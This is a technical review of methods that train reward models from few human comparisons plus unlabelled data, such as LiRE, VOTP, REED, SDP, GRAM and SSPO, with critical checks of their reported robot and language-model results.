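LiRE, the method of Choi and colleagues, infers extra labels from the teacher's answers. The teacher places each new segment in a ranked list by binary search, comparing it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the better or worse half, and so on. If A beats B and B beats C, the program adds a label for A over C without asking. With 500 comparisons and a new list after every 100, LiRE got about 11 training pairs from each answer. This assumes the teacher's preferences are consistent, which Choi and colleagues admit may not hold in practice. Several people also can't build one list in parallel, because each question depends on the last answer.

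On one button-pressing task, LiRE with 100 comparisons did better than reward models trained on 2,000 independent comparisons. In another test, one of the LiRE researchers answered 200 questions for each method, and LiRE succeeded 90.7% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the method using independent pairs.

The list can't do much with ten comparisons, though. Without ties, ten answers rank only about six segments, which form 15 pairs. LiRE's large lead over labels alone in the VOTP experiments therefore probably has another cause. One candidate is its linear score function, which replaces the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula with the summed rewards themselves:

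$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{R(\sigma^1)}{R(\sigma^1) + R(\sigma^2)}$$

where every reward is positive. With 500 independent comparisons, this change alone raised success on a lever-pulling task from 50.5% to 70.2%, although it made almost no difference on a box-closing task. VOTP's reward model also used the linear function for manipulation. Luu and colleagues ran SURF from its published code, so if they left the Bradley–Terry formula in place, part of VOTP's lead over SURF has nothing to do with pseudo-labels.

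VOTP's lead over LiRE comes mostly from two datasets, the hopper's medium-replay data and Plate Slide. On the other datasets, the two methods were close or LiRE was ahead. LiRE's hopper result also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26.9 across five runs. LiRE needs neither a video model nor unlabelled pairs, so it is a strong alternative where a teacher can answer questions in sequence.

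*Flow to Better* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a model trained on very few labels to judge unlabelled data. This score model ranks all the recorded trajectories and sorts them into blocks from worst to best. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, then learns to turn a trajectory from one block into one that belongs in the next block up. Applying the diffusion model several times produces improved trajectories, which the policy learns to imitate.

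This worked well on the hopper's medium-replay data, where SURF failed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on that dataset, with 15 labels, the score model's scores for whole trajectories had a correlation of 0.99 with the true totals. A trajectory can last 1,000 steps, so many errors about single steps may cancel out. A reward model trained on a handful of labels may therefore rank long trajectories well enough even if it can't rank short ones reliably. But the correlation was only 0.56 on a button-pressing task with 30 labels. Flow-to-Better is also slow to train. Zhang and colleagues report 36 hours per locomotion run, while Luu and colleagues report under two hours for VOTP.

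### The encoder, the matching and the threshold

Luu and colleagues replaced S3D with four other encoders. Two, R3M and CLIP, process single images, and the other two process video. The video models generally did better, especially on the walker and Door Open, presumably because a single frame doesn't show how a robot is moving. S3D performed consistently and has only 31 million parameters, compared with 208 million and 478 million for the other two video models.

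VOTP leaves its encoder unchanged. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) describes RAPL, a method that instead uses the human comparisons to fine-tune the encoder to represent what the user cares about. RAPL then computes the reward with optimal transport, and it reportedly reduces the amount of real human preference data needed by a factor of five.

To test the optimal transport matching, Luu and colleagues kept the video vectors but assigned labels by simple similarity. One version copied the label of the most similar labelled pair. Another averaged the vectors of the preferred clips and those of the rejected clips, and compared new clips with the two averages. A third weighted the labels of all the pairs by similarity. Optimal transport did better than all three, which is good evidence that the matching contributes something beyond the video model. Averaging the vectors did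 worst, which they attribute to the loss of fine distinctions between clips. Two measures of distance gave similar average scores, 71.3 and 70.7.

The reward model's settings also include a "subsample length" of 64 steps for 100-step segments and 42 steps for 64-step segments. This looks like temporal cropping, but the ablations don't test it.

Raising the threshold generally improved performance, but on the hopper's medium-replay dataset the highest value was slightly worse. The number of unlabelled pairs was fixed because rendering video takes time, so a stricter threshold left the reward model with fewer pseudo-labels.

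Luu and colleagues also checked the pseudo-labels against the scripted teacher, which Park and colleagues had not done for SURF. Between 90.3% and 98.8% were correct on three locomotion datasets, and between 93.1% and 97.4% on three of the manipulation tasks. On Sweep Into, only 67.0% were correct, where guessing would give 50%, but VOTP still succeeded 57.6% of the time, compared with 59.0% when every label was correct. The mistakes may have been mostly in pairs of nearly equal value, or label quality may have had little effect on this dataset.

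Changing the appearance of the unlabelled videos did little harm. When Luu and colleagues altered the lighting, textures or background in two manipulation tasks, average success stayed between 73.6% and 81.6%, compared with 77.6% in the original setting. The policy took the robot's state as input, so these tests show only how the changes affected the labelling.

### How many labels VOTP saves

Luu and colleagues ran the labels-only method with larger budgets, up to 1,000 comparisons, to find how many it needed to match training on the true reward. It needed roughly 50 to 100 on locomotion tasks and about 1,000 on manipulation tasks. VOTP matched training on the true reward with fewer comparisons on every dataset they tested except the walker's medium-replay data.

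This measures the saving much more directly than Park and colleagues' comparison on Window Open. The most favourable case is Door Open, where VOTP passed the true-reward level with ten comparisons, so it needed about one-hundredth as many as the labels-only method. With ten comparisons, VOTP was 12 points short of the true reward on Drawer Open and 8 points short on Sweep Into. The labels-only method is also a weak baseline, since LiRE matched VOTP on Door Open with ten comparisons.

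Most of these labels were scripted. In a separate test on seven datasets, Luu and colleagues replaced them with human labels, including some from four people without a robotics background. The average score fell only from 78.6 to 75.5. But on the walker's medium-expert dataset, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, below the 100.7 that IQL reached with zero reward.

### Trials on a robot arm

The last experiment used a real robot arm with seven joints on two tasks, lifting a banana from a plate and pulling open a drawer. An operator recorded 40 or 50 attempts at each task by controlling the arm from a keyboard, and about half succeeded. A person compared five pairs of clips for the banana task and ten for the drawer task. Each clip was 16 steps long, or 1.6 seconds. VOTP added pseudo-labels for 2,000 and 3,000 further pairs, respectively.

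| Method | Lift Banana, successes in 10 | Drawer Open, successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 2 | 4 |
| Labels only | 5 | 5 |
| VOTP | 8 | 7 |

Ten attempts per task are too few to establish much. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 44% to 97% (95% confidence interval). If VOTP and the labels-only method were equally good at lifting the banana, VOTP would still lead by at least three successes about 17% of the time, given their combined total of 13. If they were equally good at the drawer task, VOTP would lead by two or more about a third of the time. With both tasks combined, chance would give VOTP a lead at least as large as the observed 15 successes to 10 about 10% of the time.

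VOTP's advantage over behavioural cloning on the banana task is less likely to be due to chance, but cloning copies failed demonstrations along with successful ones. Luu and colleagues also plot the rewards for one successful and one failed attempt. The labels-only model gave high rewards to part of the failure, while VOTP's model distinguished the two attempts. In *Age of Robots Making Human-Like Judgments*, a press release from the researchers' university, KAIST, co-author Chang Yoo calls VOTP "a core technology that will accelerate the era of robots making human-like judgments", but the robot trials are far too small to support that claim.

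### Supervision borrowed from a video model

VOTP relies on human input beyond its ten comparisons. Its video model, S3D, learned from about a hundred million narrated clips, so VOTP replaces many judgements about one robot with a huge amount of general information that people had already recorded. "Ten labels" therefore doesn't fully describe what the reward model learned from. Users still have less labelling to do, because the video model is already available and serves many tasks, but how much less depends on how well it represents the task.

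Luu and colleagues warn that biases in the video model may carry over into the reward and then into the robot's behaviour. VOTP assumes that clips that look alike deserve the same judgement, but Kang and colleagues' similarity trap directly challenges this assumption. The camera may also miss something that matters. For example, the locomotion tasks reward a robot for using little energy, but two gaits that look the same can use different amounts.

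Choosing the threshold is a more immediate difficulty. Luu and colleagues used 0.15 or 0.2 for locomotion, 0.35 to 0.45 for manipulation and 0.6 for the real robot. With one unlabelled pair at a time, a threshold of 0.15 requires at least 57.5% of the preferred clips' material to go to one clip, and a threshold of 0.6 requires at least 80%. They recommend choosing a value within the range of scores that VOTP produces, which can be seen without further labels. Finding the best value in that range requires either the true reward or repeated trials of the finished policy. Holding back two or three of only ten comparisons to check the pseudo-labels would hardly help a user tell a good threshold from a bad one.

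## Learning from unlabelled experience without guessing preferences

SURF, STRAPPER and VOTP use unlabelled segments by guessing which of two a teacher would prefer. But recordings of an agent's behaviour also show some things without any guessing, such as which state followed each action. Sometimes a person also knows roughly how good a whole batch of recordings is, for example because the agent was moving at random. Two methods train the reward model on this kind of information as well as the teacher's comparisons.

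### Predicting the next state

PEBBLE's reward model scores each state-action pair separately and learns only from compared segments, so it is not trained to predict what an action leads to. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023) introduce REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), which adds a second training task that uses every recorded step.

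One network turns the state into a vector, another does the same for the action, and a third combines the two into a vector $z_t$. A simple linear layer then predicts the vector of the next state from $z_t$. The program also encodes the state that actually followed, and a few small layers convert the two results into a prediction $\hat y_{t+1}$ and a target $y_{t+1}$. In the version called distillation, the loss is

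$$L = -\cos(\hat y_{t+1},\, y_{t+1})$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. In the contrastive version, the prediction must instead be closer to the true next state than to the other states in the batch.

Another linear layer computes the reward from the same $z_t$. Both layers are too simple to compute the consequences of an action, so $z_t$ has to contain that information already. If two actions lead to similar next states, their vectors should be similar, and so should their rewards. A comparison involving one action then also affects the reward computed for the other.

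REED runs this training just before each session with the teacher. With a budget of 50 comparisons on Walker-walk, it holds ten sessions, 20,000 steps apart. The comparisons cover at most 5,000 steps, while the prediction task can use all of the roughly 200,000 steps recorded by the time of the last session.

The simulator records the true next state, so this task can't reinforce the reward model's mistakes the way pseudo-labels can. The distillation version can still collapse, meaning that the encoder gives every state the same vector. Every prediction is then correct and the loss reaches its minimum of −1, but the encoder has learned nothing. Collapse was common in Meta-world's robot-arm tasks, where the recorded states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9 to begin with. The contrastive version was more robust because it has to pick out the true next state, which is impossible if all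 the vectors are identical.

### Checking the tenfold saving

Metcalf and colleagues write that REED with 50 comparisons performs as well as existing methods with 500 on three locomotion tasks. They also ran PEBBLE at several comparison budgets in the same setting, with a scripted teacher and ten runs each, so we can check the claim against their results. The scores below are averages over all of training, and a score of 1 means the agent did as well as SAC trained on the true reward.

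| Task | REED contrastive, 50 | REED distillation, 50 | SURF, 50 | PEBBLE, 50 | PEBBLE, 100 | PEBBLE, 200 | PEBBLE, 500 | PEBBLE, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

To match contrastive REED with 50 comparisons, PEBBLE needed about 200 on Cheetah-run (four times as many), between 200 and 500 on Walker-walk, and almost 1,000 on Quadruped-walk (nearly 20 times as many). REED with 50 comparisons matched PEBBLE with 500 only on Quadruped-walk. These ratios are rough because the standard deviations are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

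The paper also gives inconsistent Quadruped-walk figures for contrastive REED, with 0.31 in the main table and 0.83 in the appendix and abstract. The main table lists the same 0.83, with the same standard deviation, under a rival method called MRN, so it probably swaps the two methods' entries.

REED also did better than SURF on these tasks at equal budgets. With 500 comparisons, contrastive REED scored 0.90 on Walker-walk, 0.94 on Cheetah-run and 1.10 on Quadruped-walk, while SURF scored 0.78, 0.56 and 0.80. Scores on the robot-arm tasks were much closer, and SURF was slightly ahead in three of four cases. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the two methods could work together, but they didn't test the combination.

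To check that the reward itself had improved, they froze some of the learned reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch. Agents trained on REED's rewards did better than those trained on PEBBLE's.

When the scripted teacher answered 10% of comparisons wrongly, REED's lead over PEBBLE on Quadruped-walk at 50 comparisons shrank from 0.45 to 0.09. On Walker-walk, REED kept about half of its lead. These results fit poorly with the paper's statement that knowing the dynamics helps most when labels are wrong.

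### Where predicting the next state helps less

REED needs a slightly different reward network from PEBBLE's because it encodes states and actions separately before combining them. Metcalf and colleagues tested this network without the prediction task and concluded that it makes no meaningful difference. This holds on Walker-walk, where the new network alone did slightly worse than PEBBLE. But on Button Press with 2,500 comparisons, PEBBLE scored 0.37, the new network alone 0.58 and contrastive REED 0.49. The new network alone also beat REED at the three larger budgets, up to 20,000 comparisons. The gain over PEBBLE on Button Press therefore seems to come from the architecture, not from unlabelled experience.

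Metcalf and colleagues attribute the weaker robot-arm results to the similarity of the recorded states. An arm moves little from one step to the next, so predicting the next state is easy and the encoder learns little from it. Similarly, they say that adding REED to the older on-policy baseline brought only small gains because that agent learned slowly and so produced less varied experience. REED improved this baseline on Quadruped-walk but not on Walker-walk or Cheetah-run.

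More generally, REED assumes that what helps to predict the next state also helps to judge behaviour. This is plausible for walking, where speed and balance matter for both. It would be less plausible if people cared about a detail that hardly affects the robot's movement, such as whether it is carrying the right cup. The encoder would be unlikely to learn to represent that detail until the teacher's comparisons depended on it.

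An experiment with images tested whether any extra task would have worked as well as next-state prediction. The reward model's encoder instead learned to match each image with an altered copy. On Walker-walk with 50 comparisons, this scored 0.06, the same as plain PEBBLE, while contrastive REED scored 0.28. With 1,000 comparisons, image matching scored 0.46, PEBBLE 0.11 and contrastive REED 0.61. So augmenting the reward model's images helped, but only with more labels. On Cheetah-run, all the methods scored so low that the differences mean little.

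In a later method, *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) learn a model of the environment from the same kind of recordings and use it to estimate which steps in a segment decided a comparison. The model is a transformer, a network that gives each earlier step an attention weight when it predicts what happens next. Steps with more weight should receive a larger share of the segment's predicted reward. If the predicted total is 20 and one step has 10% of the attention, the target for that step is 2, and an extra loss pulls its reward towards that value.

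This assumes that the steps most useful for forecasting also decided the teacher's preference, which is a stronger assumption than REED makes. Verma and Metcalf, whose baselines included SURF, report success rates of at least 80% on Meta-world tasks with as few as half the comparisons.

### Labelling bad behaviour with the lowest reward

In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) add a judgement about how good the behaviour was, whereas REED learns only what happened. Their method, sub-optimal data pre-training (SDP), takes 50,000 steps from an agent that acts at random, so its behaviour is probably bad, and gives every step the lowest possible reward, which is 0 in the locomotion tasks.

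SDP first trains the reward model to predict this value for all 50,000 steps, with a squared-error loss. It then puts the same steps in the agent's replay buffer and lets the agent train and act for a while before the teacher's first session. The teacher judges only the new behaviour. Without this preparation, the reward model would score flailing more or less at random, and the teacher would have to use up comparisons to correct it.

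Training then continues with PEBBLE or a similar method, which relabels the buffer as usual, so later comparisons can correct the initial zeros. When Muslimani and Taylor kept the zeros fixed in a test on Walker-walk, performance was worse.

They also tested whether the reward model needs real behaviour for this or only training to predict zero. Training it on random numbers instead of recorded steps, or setting all its weights to zero, gave significantly worse final performance. Using 15,000 steps worked better than using 5,000. The data doesn't have to come from the same task. For Walker-walk, recordings of a half-trained robot learning to stand worked about as well as random movement.

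In effect, a person makes one coarse judgement about 50,000 steps, which takes almost no labelling time. But SDP needs those recordings before it starts. *UBP2* (2026) describes a method that starts with no recorded behaviour and calls this a more realistic test of how efficiently a method uses feedback.

### When a good step gets a zero

Muslimani and Taylor argue that the zeros introduce little error, because random behaviour earns almost no true reward. Their measurements support this for Cheetah-run, where no random step earned more than 0.007 out of a possible 1. On Walker-walk, the highest was about 0.29. But on Quadruped-walk, the true rewards of random steps ranged from 0 to nearly 1, so some steps that earned close to the maximum reward were given the minimum label.

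Suppose some of those steps show the robot standing steadily, with a true reward of 0.8 each, and SDP labels them 0. The agent then discovers a new movement, lunging forward and falling over, with a true reward of 0.05 per step. The reward model wasn't trained on any lunges and happens to score this one at 0.1 per step. Over 50 steps, the totals are as follows.

| Behaviour | True total | Predicted total after pre-training |
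|---|---|---|
| Standing | 40 | 0 |
| Lunging and falling | 2.5 | 5 |

The Bradley–Terry model turns the predicted gap of 5 into a 99.3% chance that the teacher prefers the lunge. If the teacher compares the two and correctly prefers standing, the loss is 5.0, compared with 0.69 for an undecided model, so a single comparison pushes the model strongly towards correcting the mistake. But the teacher may never see that comparison, because SDP doesn't draw pairs from the original recordings. Standing can appear in a pair only if the agent stands again, which the learned reward discourages.

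Adding SURF could make this worse. A pair with a confidence of 99.3% passes SURF's 99% threshold, so the program would pseudo-label the lunge as the better behaviour and train on that label.

SDP failed in an extreme case of this mistake, when Muslimani and Taylor used recordings of a fully trained agent on Cheetah-run and labelled them all 0. Milder errors seem tolerable, since SDP improved PEBBLE's final score on Quadruped-walk from 350 to 753 even though some of its labels were badly wrong. The risk is greatest when failed attempts include steps that success requires. For example, if a robot arm reaches the handle of a drawer but doesn't open it, labelling the whole attempt 0 also penalises the reach.

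### Equal budgets with and without pseudo-labels

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four existing methods, PEBBLE, SURF, MRN and RUNE, the last of which explores where its reward models disagree. They gave the original versions the same random data, so the experiment tests how SDP uses the data, not just the benefit of having it. Across nine simulated tasks with five runs each, SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of 36 cases and never significantly worsened either.

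The table gives final results for PEBBLE and SURF. The first four rows show average returns, with a maximum of 1,000, and the others show success rates in per cent.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | SDP + PEBBLE | SDP + SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 48 | 226 | 83 | 534 | 324 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 174 | 202 | 490 | 436 |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | 583 | 643 | 705 | 682 |
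| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 350 | 551 | 753 | 768 |
| Hammer | 7,500 | 10 | 0 | 66 | 36 |
| Door-unlock | 500 | 42 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Door-lock | 500 | 38 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Drawer-open | 1,000 | 4 | 20 | 36 | 80 |
| Window-open | 200 | 34 | 14 | 54 | 66 |

SDP with PEBBLE had a higher average than plain SURF on all nine tasks. Muslimani and Taylor didn't test these differences for significance, and with five runs, several could be due to chance. Adding SURF's pseudo-labels and cropping to SDP didn't consistently help. It raised the average on three tasks, most clearly Drawer-open, and lowered it on five.

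SURF did unusually badly in these experiments, though. It fell below PEBBLE on four tasks, whereas Park and colleagues had found it better on every task they tried. The budgets, the reward network and some of the network's training settings differed between the two studies, so these results may understate how well SURF can perform.

The paper also seems to have swapped the p-values for SURF and RUNE on Door-unlock and Window-open. On Door-unlock, SDP raised SURF's success rate from 20% to 80%, with a reported p-value of 0.354, but raised RUNE's only from 26% to 36%, with a reported p-value of 0.02. Correcting both swaps would leave the total of 23 unchanged but increase the number of tasks on which SDP significantly improved SURF from four to six.

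REED and SDP have each been compared directly with SURF, but only by their own developers. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a more recent test at a fixed budget on six locomotion tasks. It compares a rating-based method with PEBBLE, SURF and a method called QPA, but does not include REED or SDP.

None of the SDP experiments measures how many comparisons SDP saves. On Walker-walk, Muslimani and Taylor varied the number of labels, but used numerical ratings from a scripted teacher instead of comparisons. SDP did better than the baseline with 60, 100 and 200 ratings, but they don't report how many ratings the baseline would have needed to match it.

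### Sixteen human teachers

Muslimani and Taylor then replaced the scripted teacher with 16 people, who taught agents to swing up and balance a pole. Seven worked on a simple pendulum, with 40 comparisons per agent, and twelve worked on a pole attached to a moving cart, with 48; three did both. Each participant trained one agent with SDP and one with PEBBLE.

SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE on both tasks, in either final performance or learning speed. On the cart task, it worked about as well with human teachers as with the scripted one. This is better evidence than most methods in this area have, because people made the comparisons and both methods received the same number of them.

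The conditions were favourable, however. Muslimani and Taylor chose these tasks because agents can learn them from few comparisons, and a pole that hangs down is easy to recognise as a failure. They instructed participants to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, even if both were bad, which brought the answers closer to a script's. Twelve of the sixteen participants had a background in AI or machine learning. The paper reports no significant differences between demographic groups, but with seven or twelve people per task, only a very large difference would have shown up.

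A session on one task took 1 to 1.5 hours. Even at ten seconds each, the 96 comparisons for two agents on the cart task would take only 16 minutes, so halving the number of comparisons would have saved each participant about eight minutes. Participants presumably spent much of the remaining time on instructions, practice and waiting for the agents to train.

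## Unlabelled responses in language-model training (SSRM, GRAM, SSPO and PerSPL)

In language-model training, the unlabelled data is text. A model can write any number of answers to a prompt, and developers already have large collections of questions with answers. Some of this text includes two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model can pseudo-label such a pair much as SURF labels two segments. Most of it consists of unpaired responses, which are harder to use because a model that learns from comparisons has to judge them without an alternative answer.

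### Unlabelled pairs

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He and colleagues, 2024) applies self-training to pairs. Its method, SSRM, trains a reward model on a small set of comparisons, uses it to predict the better answer in each unlabelled pair, adds the confident predictions to the training data and repeats. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses SSRM as a baseline, with three rounds and a confidence threshold of 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this threshold requires a score gap of 1.4, compared with 4.6 for SURF's threshold of 0.99.

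*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses unlabelled pairs without pseudo-labels. Its reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers, then outputs A or B to indicate the better one. In the first stage of training, the model learns to write both answers from the prompt alone. As in REED's next-state prediction, the correct output is already in the data, so no preferences have to be guessed.

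The second stage uses ordinary comparisons with label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain. Let $d$ be the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct letter and the wrong one, and let $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. The loss is then the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on the gap:

$$L = -\log \sigma(d) + \epsilon\, d$$

GRAM uses $\epsilon = 0.1$, which puts the lowest loss at a gap of 2.2, where the predicted probability is 90%. The penalty discourages wider gaps, whereas STRAPPER's peer term keeps widening the gap.

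For the first stage, Wang and colleagues took 400,000 pairs from an existing preference dataset and hid the labels. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the better answer 85.1% of the time. A similar model trained without the first stage scored 80.0%, or 80.7% with label smoothing, so most of the improvement seems to come from the unlabelled pairs.

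GRAM also adapted to judging summaries with few further labels. It reached 75.6% accuracy with 3,000 summary comparisons, while a reward model trained on all 92,000 reached 77.8%. The 3,000 excludes the large set of general comparisons GRAM had already learned from, so the overall saving in labels was less than thirtyfold.

A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the unlabelled data. With 5,000 summary comparisons and no first stage, accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. A first stage on 100,000 unlabelled pairs raised accuracy to 67.4% when the pairs contained no summaries and to 74.7% when they were all summaries.

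Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R2*, returned to pseudo-labels and added written reasons. They trained a separate model on 40,500 comparisons with human explanations to write a reason for any label. This model supplied reasons for a million labelled comparisons, and the reward model learned to write a reason before its verdict. Three rounds of self-training followed, each with 500,000 new unlabelled pairs. In each round, the reward model labelled the pairs by majority vote over several attempts, they discarded low-confidence verdicts, and the separate model wrote the reasons.

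Adding reasons and unlabelled pairs raised accuracy on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, to 85.7%, from 79.2% for a model trained on the same labels alone. The comparison doesn't show how much each addition contributed. Accuracy rose most as the training data grew to 1.5 million examples, of which a million were probably labelled.

The written reasons also bring a new form of confirmation bias, because the separate model generates a justification for whatever verdict it receives, even when the pseudo-label is wrong. The filters check the length and format of a reason but not whether it is sound. Wang and colleagues describe their work as the first to apply self-training to reward models, although SSRM had done so earlier.

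### A threshold for single answers (SSPO)

Developers can also train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model's own probabilities serve as scores, and training makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. SSPO, the method of Lee and colleagues, takes its score from SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO:

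$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the language model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With $\beta = 10$, the score is ten times the average log-probability per token. If that average is −0.8 for the preferred answer and −1.1 for the rejected one, the scores are −8 and −11. The loss on a labelled pair is the Bradley–Terry loss after subtracting a margin of 2 from the gap between the scores. In this example, the gap falls from 3 to 1 and the loss is 0.31.

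For each unpaired response, Lee and colleagues imagine a second answer exactly on the border between winning and losing, and use a threshold $\delta$ in place of its unknown score. Responses that score above $\delta$ get the pseudo-label "winning", and the rest get "losing".

The labelled pairs determine the threshold. The program places a small bell curve on the score of each winning answer and averages the curves, which gives a smooth estimate $\hat p_w$ of how winning scores are distributed. It does the same for losing answers to obtain $\hat p_l$. This technique is known as kernel density estimation. The program then searches for the threshold with the lowest Bayes risk, the probability of putting an answer on the wrong side:

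$$\hat R(\delta) = q \int_{-\infty}^{\delta} \hat p_w(r)\, dr + (1-q) \int_{\delta}^{\infty} \hat p_l(r)\, dr$$

where $q$ is the assumed share of winning answers, normally 0.5. Suppose that 20% of the winning curve lies below one threshold and 30% of the losing curve lies above it. The risk is 25%. If a slightly higher threshold changes those shares to 24% and 22%, the risk falls to 23%, so the program would choose the higher one.

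Scores drift as the language model trains, so the program estimates a new threshold for every batch and smooths it over time. The smoothing is important because labelled pairs are rare. One experiment had 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unpaired responses. If the program mixed them in proportion, a batch of 64 would contain fewer than two labelled pairs on average, too few to estimate a distribution.

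The loss is $-\log \sigma(r - \delta)$ for a pseudo-winning response and $-\log \sigma(\delta - r)$ for a pseudo-losing one. SSPO does not filter pseudo-labels by confidence, so every unpaired response affects training. Responses nearest the threshold $\delta$, whose pseudo-labels are least certain, affect it most. Before multiplying by $q$ or $1-q$, the gradient with respect to the score $r$ has size 0.5 at the threshold and 0.05 at a distance of 3. This contradicts Lee and colleagues' statement that responses far above the threshold give a strong signal.

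A schedule limits the damage from early mistakes by starting with the labelled pairs and gradually giving more weight to the pseudo-labels. At training step $t$, the total loss is

$$\gamma_t L_{\text{labelled}} + (1-\gamma_t) L_{\text{unpaired}}, \qquad \gamma_t = \max\big(\gamma_{\min},\, e^{-\lambda t}\big)$$

With a decay rate $\lambda$ of 0.005, one of several used in the experiments, the weight on the labelled pairs falls to 0.61 after 100 steps and 0.22 after 300. Its minimum, $\gamma_{\min}$, is the labelled share of the data, which is 2.9% with 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unpaired responses.

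### One per cent against ten per cent

Lee and colleagues trained several language models on 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 comparisons. The unpaired responses came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations meant for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. The table shows win rates in per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model, GPT-4-Turbo, judges the answers against a reference. The win rates are adjusted for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

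| Method | Mistral 7B, 1% of labels | Mistral 7B, 10% | Llama 3 8B, 1% | Llama 3 8B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| ORPO | 15.0 | 16.7 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| SimPO | 13.2 | 18.1 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| KTO | 16.4 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| SSRM | 14.9 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| SPA | 18.2 | 19.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 | 14.8 | 20.7 |
| DPO plus fine-tuning on the unpaired responses | 26.5 | 29.5 | not reported | not reported |

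The first four methods use only the labelled pairs. SPA has the language model write and judge new pairs, and SSRM pseudo-labels existing ones. The paper's headline result is on Mistral, where SSPO with 1% of the labels scored 26.7 and the best of these six methods with 10% scored 19.1. The result doesn't hold on Llama 3, where SSPO with 1% scored 14.8 and KTO with 10% scored 16.7.

The last row, from an appendix, adds ordinary fine-tuning on the same UltraChat responses to DPO, treating all of them as good answers. With 1% of the labels, this raised DPO from 17.0 to 26.5, which accounts for nearly all of SSPO's headline gain over DPO. SSPO's threshold, densities and pseudo-labels added at most another 0.2 points. With 10% of the labels, the difference was 0.5 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that SSPO's advantage comes from extracting hidden preferences, but they report no spread across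 runs, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

SPA scored 26.2 with all of UltraFeedback. SSPO matched that with a hundredth of the labels, but so did DPO with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on existing answers may well reduce the number of comparisons a developer needs. Testing this would require training a model on the UltraChat responses alone. If that model also scored about 26, the 611 comparisons would have contributed almost nothing.

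A case study in the paper also suggests that the SSPO model imitates UltraChat. When asked how to sew on a button, a model trained with KTO gave two vague sentences, while the SSPO model wrote numbered steps. UltraChat contains a numbered guide to the same task, and plain fine-tuning could teach that format just as well.

Other parts of SSPO made only modest differences on Mistral. With 1% of the labels, SSPO scored 26.0 with fixed equal weights for the labelled and unpaired losses and 26.7 with the schedule. With 10% of the labels, changing the assumed share of winning responses from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9 lowered the score from 30.0 to about 25.6. The table may understate SSRM's ability. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, SSRM scored about 5.4 out of 10 on Mistral, while every other method scored at least 7.5, which suggests that something went wrong in this reproduction.

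UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI, as its full title, *UltraFeedback: Boosting Language Models with Scaled AI Feedback*, indicates. An AI also judged the results, so the 1% figure involves no human preferences in training or evaluation. Lee and colleagues motivate SSPO with the time and expense of expert comparisons, which they estimate take 5 to 10 minutes and cost $10 to $30 each. At those rates, using 611 comparisons instead of 6,113 would save 459 to 917 hours and $55,000 to $165,000. However, the experiment shows only that a model can be trained with fewer AI labels, which are cheap and probably more consistent than labels from many different people.

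The saving in labels is clearer in a toy experiment, where each prompt was ten random words and the shortest word was always a better answer than the longest. With 1,000 unpaired examples, SSPO reached 84.1% accuracy from 10 labelled pairs, about the same as DPO from 100 (84.6%). With 10,000 pairs, the two methods were equally accurate. But this task suits a threshold unusually well, since a three-letter word is likely to be a good answer whatever the other nine words are.

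In another version of the toy experiment, Lee and colleagues swapped half the labels and still reported 75.7% accuracy for SSPO from 10 pairs. They take this as a sign of robustness, but labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, so the accuracy must have another source. GPT-2, the model used, may already have assigned higher probabilities to short words, and self-training could have strengthened that tendency. The result could also be due to chance, since accuracy fell to 56.3% with 100 such pairs.

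### The separation theorem

SSPO comes with a theorem that is supposed to justify its threshold. Suppose there are $n$ labelled pairs, and the winning and losing scores have means $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$. Both distributions must be sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are at least as rare as in a normal distribution of a given variance. That variance is called the variance proxy, written $\sigma_w^2$ or $\sigma_l^2$. If

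$$n\left(e^{-t_l^2/2\sigma_l^2} + e^{-t_w^2/2\sigma_w^2}\right) \le \alpha$$

and $\delta = \mu_l + t_l = \mu_w - t_w$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every labelled losing answer scores at or below $\delta$ and every labelled winning answer scores at or above it.
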